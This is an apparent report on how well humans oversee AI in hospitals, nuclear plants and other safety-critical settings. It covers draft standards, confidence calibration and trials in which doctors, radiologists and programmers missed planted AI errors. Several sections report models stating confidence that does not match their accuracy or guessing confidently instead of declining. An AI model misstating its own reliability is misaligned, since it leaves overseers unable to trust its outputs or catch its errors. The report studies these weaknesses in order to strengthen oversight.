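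The draft has a clause on the hierarchy of risk control, followed by clauses on implementing and verifying the controls and on evaluating the risk that remains. CEN-CENELEC define verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that something meets its specified requirements. The evidence can come from tests or from other methods, such as reviewing documents. Written procedures and signature logs might therefore be enough to verify that "a doctor reviews every draft", but verifying that "doctors catch at least 90% of harmful drafts" requires measuring the share they catch.

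The separate draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is newer. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition, published on 7 August 2026 with a comment period until 7 October, so the text may still change. DIN lists clauses on these subjects, among others:

- the timeframe for a person to react, and cases where intervening in real time is technically infeasible
- overload and conflict
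- retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring
- measures that the deployer carries out, including limitations on residual risk
- awareness of automation bias, and testing for it
- the independence and competence of people who check biometric matches

The draft covers subjects closer to a safety engineer's concerns than Article 14 does. The Act requires overseers to be able to intervene but sets no time for it, whereas process engineers give no credit for an operator's response if the operator has too little time. The draft lists alert-triggered intervention, which resembles a plant operator's response to an alarm, separately from retrospective review and continuous monitoring. A doctor's approval of each AI draft before it takes effect doesn't fit neatly into any of these three categories.

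Two of the clauses could matter a great deal for credit. The clause on residual risk, in the part about deployers' measures, would be a natural place to limit how much risk a provider may leave to the deployer's staff. Such a limit would work much like the chemical engineers' cap on credit. The clause on testing for automation bias goes further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness of it. If the final standard makes such tests compulsory, providers will need evidence of how people behave with their systems. None of the headings mentions a detection rate or a numerical credit for the overseer.

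### Medical software

ISO/TS 24971-2 gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning, but it excludes large language models and generative AI. If the hospitals' system uses a language model to write its drafts, the supplier has to use ISO 14971 itself, which sets no detection rate.

US law gives much more weight to a clinician's ability to check a recommendation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if, among other conditions, it enables health professionals to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies these conditions.

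The condition is sensible, because a doctor who can see the patient's kidney function and the dosing guideline has a better chance of spotting a wrong dose than one who sees only the dose. The guidance also treats urgent decisions differently, since a clinician may have no time for an independent review. But the condition requires only that a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation. It doesn't require evidence that she does so, or that she catches errors when she does. If the hospitals' software met all the conditions, it would fall outside device regulation whether doctors caught 90% of its errors or 35%.

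In England, the National Health Service (NHS) has two clinical safety standards for health IT systems. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case and a clinician responsible for safety. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch errors should therefore have to justify that reliance in its safety case. The standards don't prescribe a detection rate, so how well the reliance is justified depends on the people who write and review the case.

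NHS England has also issued guidance on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical notes. NHS England expects suppliers and NHS organisations to follow the two safety standards, and clinicians to review the drafts before using them. The clinician was present for the consultation, so she can compare the draft with what she remembers, but the duty to review does not establish how many mistakes she will find, especially omissions.

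### Supervising AI in nuclear plants

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned and published *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) by the consultancy Adelard. The report examines what supervising an AI system involves in more detail than the AI Act does, but its recommendations are Adelard's and aren't ONR policy.

Adelard describes three levels of human involvement. A person can start every task, mediate all or the most important decisions, or supervise and step in when necessary. Adelard attributes these levels to EU legislation, although Article 14 doesn't contain them. It considers mediating decisions the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses, but warns that it may not suit systems that decide quickly or process large volumes of data. As a system becomes more autonomous, operators find it harder to detect and control failures.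 A plant may therefore have to reduce the system's autonomy, and Adelard says AI will most likely not be an option for some highly critical functions.

Adelard also separates several activities that are usually grouped under "human oversight". An operator first suspects a problem and tells someone who can investigate. Someone then has to confirm that there is an error, find its cause, stop it doing more harm and correct it. A stop button helps only with the later activities. The first suspicion depends greatly on the operator's experience, and Adelard wants operators to challenge the system when they feel it necessary, even if the investigation finds nothing wrong. To help them investigate, the system should keep logs and let them trace the data behind a result.

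This is stricter than requiring that a person be able to intervene. Adelard wants designers to work out how the AI could fail in different scenarios and how an operator would detect each failure. But it assigns the operator no failure probability in its discussion of human supervision. It also calls for more research on what operators need to detect AI errors, which is hard to reconcile with giving large credit for their detection now.

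A plant also can't rely on the AI system's own estimate of its reliability to decide which outputs operators should check. Many systems attach a confidence value to each output, but Adelard warns that these values are approximations at best, and that engineers should not treat them as probabilities or base reliability calculations on them. If a system reports 95% confidence, the plant can't assume that it is wrong one time in twenty.

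Explanations have a similar weakness. Adelard holds that current AI technologies can't meaningfully explain their outputs, though people can follow some simpler models, such as decision trees. This complicates the American condition for medical software. A language model can cite a dosing guideline beside its draft, and the doctor can check whether the guideline supports the dose. But she still won't know whether the model used the guideline to choose the dose, or which other details in the patient's notes affected the dose.

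Adelard compares AI faults to illnesses that people diagnose from symptoms, such as strange outputs or unexpected behaviour. Some faults have no symptoms that an operator can recognise. Adelard gives the example of an output that is wrong but highly plausible. An operator may therefore have the training, authority and stop button that Article 14 calls for and still see no reason to intervene.

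## Confidently wrong outputs and whether a user can see the error

The doctor knows something has gone wrong if the hospitals' AI system crashes, but she may get no sign if it writes a fluent prescription for ten times the right dose. Whether she can see the error depends on the kind of error and what she can compare the draft with.

### What counts as confidently wrong

A confidently wrong output is an incorrect output that looks like a correct one and carries no sign of doubt or failure. Other events at the invented hospitals can look similar in a log but give the doctor something different to go on:

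| Event | What the doctor sees | Is the draft wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | No draft | There is none |
| Announced failure | A message that the patient's weight is missing | There is none |
| Output marked uncertain | A draft with a note to check the dose | Perhaps |
| Correct output she dislikes | A sound draft for a drug she rarely uses | No |
| Confidently wrong output | An ordinary-looking draft | Yes |

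If a doctor replaces a correct draft because she dislikes it, the log records a correction even though she caught no error. Aviation regulators make a related distinction by rating many misleading displays as worse than blank ones.

Some researchers define silent errors by what happens inside the model. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) counts a wrong answer as a "silent failure" if an internal measure of consistency is at least 0.65. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines whether the process behind a wrong answer produced any detectable signal. These definitions help engineers build monitors. But a model can show considerable internal uncertainty and still produce a wrong draft with no warning, which appears confident to the doctor reading it.

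Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used an AI model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that went wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Potts and Sudhof describe two common patterns. In a "confidence trap", the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. In a "silent mismatch", the AI gives a plausible answer to a different request from the one the user meant.

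The 79% probably overstates how often users were fooled. Most of the conversations contained only one user message, so a user who spotted the mistake and left would count as showing no sign of noticing it. In longer conversations the share was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but users could not have objected to the new answers because they never saw them.

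People find some errors that automated checks miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses eight weeks of failures in a working AI agent, including confident reports of a crisis that did not exist. Thousands of tests had prevented none of the new kinds of failure, and the best detector was a person reading the output. This is a good reason to keep human review, but it doesn't show what share of the errors reviewers catch.

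### What it takes to find an error

Errors differ in how much work it takes to find them. The hospitals' system could produce all of these:

| What it takes to find the error | Case |
|---|---|
| Reading the draft | The draft orders 5 mg twice a day and gives the daily total as 100 mg |
| Comparing the draft with a source at hand | The draft orders penicillin, and the patient's record lists a penicillin allergy |
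| Redoing the task | The dose looks normal, but this patient's weight and kidney function call for half of it |
| Redoing the task | The draft leaves out a blood thinner that the patient needs after surgery |
| More than this doctor can do | The patient is unconscious, and only another hospital, whose files the doctor can't open, has a record of her allergy |

The draft omits the blood thinner, but every line in it is correct, so the doctor will find the gap only if she works out for herself what the patient needs. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calls silent omissions the most consequential failures in safety-critical settings. An overdose can be just as deadly, but the dose appears in the draft, where the doctor can question it.

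Calculations can be similarly hard to check. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) examines AI-written programs for construction safety, 384 of which ran without an error message. Some of these still calculated wrong limits, such as a load too heavy for a scaffold. A builder would have to redo the calculation to find the error.

The same error can be obvious to one person and invisible to another. *Doctor Fry's Test* describes a model that gave a confident, mostly false account of a book it had no access to. A reader with the book could see this at once. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography, where he could recognise mistakes that a stranger would have to research. Most people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) thought they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. Such reports are weak evidence because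 people can't report errors they didn't notice.

In the previous example, 200 harmful drafts a year got past a guard, and the doctors had to catch at least 150 of them. Suppose that of the 200 errors, 40 are visible in the draft itself, 80 can be found by checking the draft against the record, 50 can be found only by redoing the task, and 30 can't be found by the doctor at all. This split is invented, but a hospital could estimate its own by reviewing past errors.

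| What the doctors do, without a single lapse | Errors they catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Read the draft | 40 | 160 |
| Also compare it with the record | 120 | 80 |
| Also redo the task | 170 | 30 |

If doctors read the draft carefully and check it perfectly against the record, more errors still remain than the agreed limit of 50. To meet the limit, they have to redo the task, which removes much of the reason for having the AI write the draft. Even then, they can miss at most 20 of the 170 errors they could catch.

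### Calibration

An AI system could help users spot doubtful drafts by giving each one a confidence value. The system is well calibrated if these values match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the drafts given 90% confidence are right.

A well-calibrated system still produces confidently wrong outputs. It is wrong on one in ten outputs at 90% confidence and one in 1,000 at 99.9%. If the hospitals' system were well calibrated and gave all 100,000 drafts 99.9% confidence, about 100 of them would be harmful, and the confidence values would not distinguish those 100 from the rest.

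The present system is right 99.5% of the time. If it gave every draft a confidence of 99.5%, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which drafts to check. A useful system also has to give wrong drafts lower confidence than right ones. Researchers measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

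### Turning confidence into an alarm

The hospitals could set a threshold and flag every draft whose confidence falls below it. Suppose, leaving the guard aside, that the system is perfectly calibrated and uses three confidence values:

| Confidence | Drafts a year | Harmful drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 80,000 | 80 |
| 99% | 18,000 | 180 |
| 88% | 2,000 | 240 |

With a threshold of 95%, the system flags 2% of the drafts, including 240 of the 500 harmful ones. The other 260 reach the doctor without a warning. With a threshold of 99.5%, it flags 20% of the drafts, including 420 of the harmful ones, and the doctors get about 47 false alarms for every real one. The 80 harmful drafts it misses still exceed the limit of 50, and the system could flag all of them only by flagging every draft.

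If the hospitals claimed the usual factor of ten for flagged drafts and nothing for the others, they would have to assume 284 harmful instructions a year at the lower threshold and 122 at the higher one. Even this credit is generous, because a low confidence value doesn't show the doctor which line of the draft is wrong, whereas a plant alarm shows the operator which tank is too full. The doctor has to find the error herself, and she may have to redo the task to do so.

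In real models, even the best available confidence threshold can leave many errors unflagged. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues studied hallucinations, which are outputs with no basis in fact. They chose questions that a model reliably answered correctly, changed the wording around each one, for instance to sound like a child asking for help, and collected the cases where the model now answered wrongly. They then calculated the confidence threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above it. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range of 9% to 43%. Simhi and colleagues used small open models from 2023 and 2024 and studied only errors on questions the models could answer, so the percentages may not carry over to the hospitals' system.

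### How well calibrated current models are

Some recent models do fairly well on short questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. They used the Brier score, the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better: a wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and one given with 50% confidence scores 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and claiming 25% confidence each time.

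Models do much worse on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list unsolved mathematical conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that proved suitable, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). The forecasts were far too high, though they still helped to show which problems were worth trying (AUC 0.714). Forecasting success on an open problem is a different task from judging a finished prescription, but a hospital could see the same pattern. It would then have to set its threshold from measured error rates, because the confidence values would be misleading.

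On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert questions, more accurate models tend to be better calibrated, but even the most accurate ones are poorly calibrated. Calibration error is roughly the gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On Scale AI's leaderboard for the test in August 2025, every model with an accuracy below 10% had a calibration error of at least 70, and the top model, with an accuracy of about 25%, had an error of 50. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 46% and also had an error of 50, according to Scale AI figures reproduced in a wiki article, *Humanity's Last Exam*. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, since its makers kept only questions that several earlier models had failed to answer correctly.

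A model can also decline to answer, which replaces a possible wrong answer with a failure the user can see. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that many tests discourage this by rewarding guesses, and it penalises wrong answers instead. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured, 67.2%, but a hallucination rate of 72.6%, which means the model gave confident wrong answers to roughly a quarter of all questions.

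Other models decline far more often when they would be wrong. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a lowest hallucination rate of 28% in November 2025. In the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. The company changed the questions in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. A model that refused every question would score 0%, so a hospital has to look at accuracy as well. Still, suppliers can evidently reduce confident guessing, and a hospital could require them to do so as a condition of purchase.

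### Stated and internal confidence

A supplier can get a confidence value by asking the model to state one or by calculating it from the model's internal probabilities. The stated value is easier to obtain but often worse. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that the stated value is generated text like the rest of the answer, and that training on text teaches a model how people express confidence, not how often the model is right.

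The evidence mostly suggests that users cannot rely on a model's stated confidence to spot its errors. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models trained to follow instructions state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. On the one task in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the stated confidence of five out of six leading models was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of four competing answers to a question. The ratings should have added up to 100%, but they added up to between 135% and 243% when the user supplied the answer, and to between 198% and 315% when it appeared as the model's own.

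*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models carry a well-calibrated internal signal of their accuracy, but that the signal behind their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the model to align the two reduced the calibration error. The hospitals should therefore ask their supplier where its confidence values come from, and test those values on real drafts.

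### What users infer from the wording

Doctors normally see only a model's text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. Their estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance. The models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so the text left out much of the information that could have warned participants of errors.

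Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent.

Steyvers and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", then selected the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people were better at judging whether the model's answers were correct. Their own answers were no more accurate, however, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a right one. Doctors checking prescriptions know far more about their subject than these participants did, and today's models are better, so the figures are a poor guide to how well doctors would detect errors. But doctors can also recognise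 that an answer is doubtful without finding the error.

Models can also word a warning too softly for it to work. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response. Many responses corrected the statement indirectly or mixed the correction with agreement, and most forms of correction did not reliably convey that the statement was false. If a doctor asks for a drug that the patient shouldn't have, a polite paragraph that mentions the problem halfway through may be little better than no warning.

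### Whether explanations and citations make errors visible

Suppliers can reply that their systems now explain their outputs and quote their sources, so users can check them. This is a strong reply for some errors. If the draft orders penicillin and quotes the line of the record that lists the allergy, the doctor no longer has to search for that line. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend showing the exact passages the system used and their dates, separating evidence from inference, and displaying conflicting sources.

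A citation helps only if the doctor reads the passage and the passage is the relevant one. Kasneci and Kasneci call it "legitimacy laundering" when a cited document lends authority to a conclusion it doesn't support. The system may also have overlooked the allergy. It will then quote other parts of the record accurately, and the citations will make the draft look better supported.

Explanations can also expose some calculation errors. If the draft shows the weight, the dose per kilogram and the multiplication, the doctor can spot a wrong weight or an arithmetic error without starting from scratch. The explanation helps her less if the system has used the wrong formula but done the arithmetic correctly. An argument against the draft may be more useful than another in its favour. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw AI-written arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions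 where the model's own guess was wrong, although this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

An explanation does little to help a doctor notice errors already visible in the draft, and a long one may make them harder to spot. For omissions, the hospitals could display every allergy and current medicine beside the draft, whether or not the AI had used them. This would expose an overlooked allergy but not the missing blood thinner, because no line in the record states that the patient needs one. No quotation can reveal an allergy that appears only in files neither the AI nor the doctor can open. A cited guideline may help if the doctor lacks only specialist knowledge.

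In the hypothetical split of 200 errors, good quotations would help doctors find the 80 errors in the record faster, but doctors could still find only 120 errors without redoing the task. To reach the required 150, explanations would have to expose at least 30 of the 50 errors that doctors can now find only by redoing the task, and doctors would have to miss none of the errors they could then find without redoing it.

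## How often people catch wrong AI outputs

A doctor who is able to spot an error in a draft may still miss it and sign the draft. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving people AI outputs with known errors and counting how many of the errors they correct. In several recent medical trials, people caught fewer than half of them.

A survey can't replace a trial for measuring how often people catch wrong AI outputs, because people can't report the errors they missed. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Most knew that generative AI makes mistakes, and many reported checking its output, for example against other online sources.

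### Why people miss errors they could see

Attention fades during long watches. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A doctor signing drafts is more active than Mackworth's observers because she has to decide on each draft, but her task may feel much the same towards the end of a shift.

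People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard, as saying that this happens in breast screening, and he puts the prevalence of cancer in a North American screening population at about 0.4%. Even if an AI system cleared half of the cases and radiologists read only the rest, the prevalence among those would still be only 0.8%. Harmful drafts at the invented hospitals are about as rare as cancers in screening, at 0.5%.

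People come to trust a machine that is usually right. If one draft in 200 is harmful, a doctor who checks perfectly has a 61% chance (0.995^100) of finding no harmful ones in her first 100 drafts. She may reasonably conclude that careful checking is seldom worth the time. She is probably right about any single draft, but the hospitals' safety case depends on her carefully checking the harmful ones.

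Automation bias takes two forms. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when an AI leaves out a blood thinner and the doctor doesn't notice. In a commission error, a person follows the machine when it is wrong, as when the AI writes ten times the correct dose and the doctor approves it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid. The students missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its wrong instructions even though their instruments contradicted them.

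### Four wrong drafts out of 18

The trial closest to the hospitals' situation is a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician read 18 messages from patients, with a reply that AI had drafted for each, and could edit the reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

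- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- advice about stomach viruses for a child who showed signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and only one physician corrected all four. The average detection rate was about 33%, which gives a risk reduction factor of 1.5. If doctors at the invented hospitals detected errors at the same rate, they would miss about 333 of the 500 harmful drafts each year.

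Physicians caught each of the four errors at similarly low rates, between 25% and 35%, although the errors required different kinds of checking. A physician could find the misspelt medicine by reading carefully, but had to think about the child's symptoms to recognise ketoacidosis. The trial therefore gives little support to the idea that people reliably catch easy errors and miss only hard ones.

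Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each wrong draft without any edits. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital therefore can't use the share of drafts that doctors edit as a detection rate. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI drafts and had to edit nearly all of them before sending, but they may have been shortening a long reply or changing its tone rather than correcting errors.

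In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the system's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, even though more than one in five was wrong.

The study involved only 20 physicians and four errors, and no real patient would suffer if a physician sent a bad reply. A physician who knows the child may also read the mother's message more carefully. Because all the physicians worked from AI drafts, the study can't show how many of the same mistakes they would have made when writing for themselves. But these limits would have to explain the large gap between the study's 33% detection rate and the 90% that the usual factor of ten would require.

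### Radiologists given wrong advice

Some of the clearest experiments involve radiologists, because researchers can use later tests to establish what a scan showed. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for findings in breast images. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

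| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well with correct suggestions, so a test with only correct outputs would have hidden most of the benefit of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were about twice as likely as the others to give the right rating, but still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience. Readers also spent less time on each mammogram as the experiment went on.

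The suggestions only seemed to come from an AI system, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe is from AI. The study also didn't compare these results with readings done without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes. This limit is more serious, because some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to rate anyway.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the system missed. The readers' median sensitivity, the share of these cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

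The order of the readings probably doesn't explain the drop, because seeing the cases a second time should, if anything, have helped the readers. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at fewer points per second on these cases with AI (0.44) than without it (0.47). This is consistent with a less thorough search, but such a small change can hardly explain the whole drop.

A safety case can't use a person's skill without AI to estimate how well they catch the AI's errors. A hospital that tested these readers alone might credit them with finding 71% of the cancers the AI misses, which would reduce missed cancers by a factor of 3.4. When they used the AI, they found 39%, a reduction by a factor of 1.6.

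The AI also marked suspicious areas on 14 sets of mammograms with no cancer. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with AI, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers had marked as suspicious when they worked alone. With AI, only two did so, even though the system had placed three marks on it. The marks had suspicion scores of 35% or less, which may have reassured the readers. Taib and colleagues conclude that suppliers should prioritise reducing the number of cancers the AI misses, because people may dismiss false alarms. This is sensible, but readers with AI still wrongly recalled women in 61% of these cases.

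False alarms from AI affected inexperienced readers more than experienced ones in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

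The experts' unchanged score in the aneurysm study doesn't show that they are immune to automation bias. The two mammography studies found that long experience does not prevent it, and the aneurysm study had only 30 readings of these scans in each group. The experts also judged 37% of the scans suspicious with or without the AI, which limits their risk reduction factor to 2.7.

Warning people that an AI system is unreliable may do little to help them catch its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound operators, cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice despite such a warning. It also notes that no comparable experiment has tested ultrasound operators while they scan, so a hospital would be guessing if it applied the chest X-ray results to them.

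### Doctors given flawed language-model advice

A doctor who consults a language model reads an argument, whereas a radiologist marks an image, and reading an argument might make errors either easier to spot or more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

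Physicians who received only sound recommendations chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those who received some flawed ones. These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups received sound recommendations. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians who received flawed recommendations were right about 62% of the time on the other three, and made about four times as many wrong diagnoses on them as the other group.

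That 62% is an estimate of how often the physicians reached the right diagnosis, and it would probably overstate how often they caught an error. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and a physician who never looked at the wrong advice could reach the right diagnosis without detecting the error. But at the invented hospitals, the doctor always sees the draft before deciding what to prescribe.

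*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) later tested a way to reduce the problem. In this trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, although the true improvement could plausibly range from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

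The traffic light does part of the error detection for the doctor, as an alarm does for operators in a chemical plant. The trial supports adding such a signal, but it tested the signal together with general information about accuracy, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A hospital would also need to know how often the other models' ratings produce a green light for a wrong recommendation.

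*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide accurately, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than people working without AI.

### Teachers' scores and programmers' code

People miss AI errors even when the errors are visible and they have good reason to look for them. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this in *EduPanel* with an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. Dong and colleagues had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points.

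The conditions favoured detection. The experts had already formed their own opinions, and their instructions warned that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores. Dong and colleagues also removed any planted error that an expert could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. The experts caught 44% of the 26 remaining errors and objected to 10% of the sound scores. They caught larger errors more often.

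In the study by Dong and colleagues, 56% of errors got past the experts, and this is the figure a safety case needs. They conclude that experts remained able to detect unreliable outputs, based on an AUC of 0.77 for telling wrong scores from right ones. That is well above chance, and better than the 0.59 to 0.60 that Steyvers and colleagues found for people judging a language model's answers. It shows that the experts didn't accept everything blindly, but it doesn't measure how many errors got through.

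The false objections matter too. Doctors with the same rates would catch 220 of the hospitals' 500 harmful drafts and question 9,950 sound ones, which is about 45 mistaken objections for every error caught. A doctor whose objections were mostly mistaken might well stop making them.

Programmers missed even more in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of how AI assistants affect developers' attention to security. In 14 coding sessions, only two participants caught security problems that nobody had told them about. One saw that a program accepted a user's identity from the request, so anybody could alter another person's profile by sending a different identity. The other asked the AI about further security concerns, and it pointed out a weakness to attacks that overload a server with traffic. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that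 still had flaws.

So only one of the 14 found a security flaw by reading the code. This isn't a detection rate for individual errors, because it counts people who caught at least one problem, and they were not all looking at the same planted flaws. It does show how much detection depends on what people think they are checking for. A program that runs and does what its user asked may look finished to someone who isn't thinking about security. A doctor who checks the dose may likewise never consider whether a drug is missing.

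### When people with AI do better

People often perform better with AI than without it. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. According to RSNA, they detected cancer more accurately with AI support than without it, and there was no evidence that they took longer. Unlike Taib and colleagues, these researchers did not set out to study the cases the AI got wrong.

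*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Most of that improvement disappeared when the suggestions were biased.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results were also more favourable for tasks that involved creating something than for tasks that involved making a decision. Doctors who sign off the work of a highly accurate system are making decisions, and the AI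 may well be better than they are at the task, so the average result gives the hospitals little reassurance.

But even when a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, the person's checking may deserve very little credit. Suppose the hospitals' doctors would write 1,000 harmful instructions a year without AI, and the AI alone would produce 500. If the doctors catch 35% of the AI's harmful instructions and never spoil a correct draft, 325 get through. That is fewer than either would produce alone, but the doctors' checking reduces the risk by a factor of only 1.5. The hospitals might have a good case for using the system, since patients are safer than before, but they couldn't claim that the doctors catch 90% of its errors.

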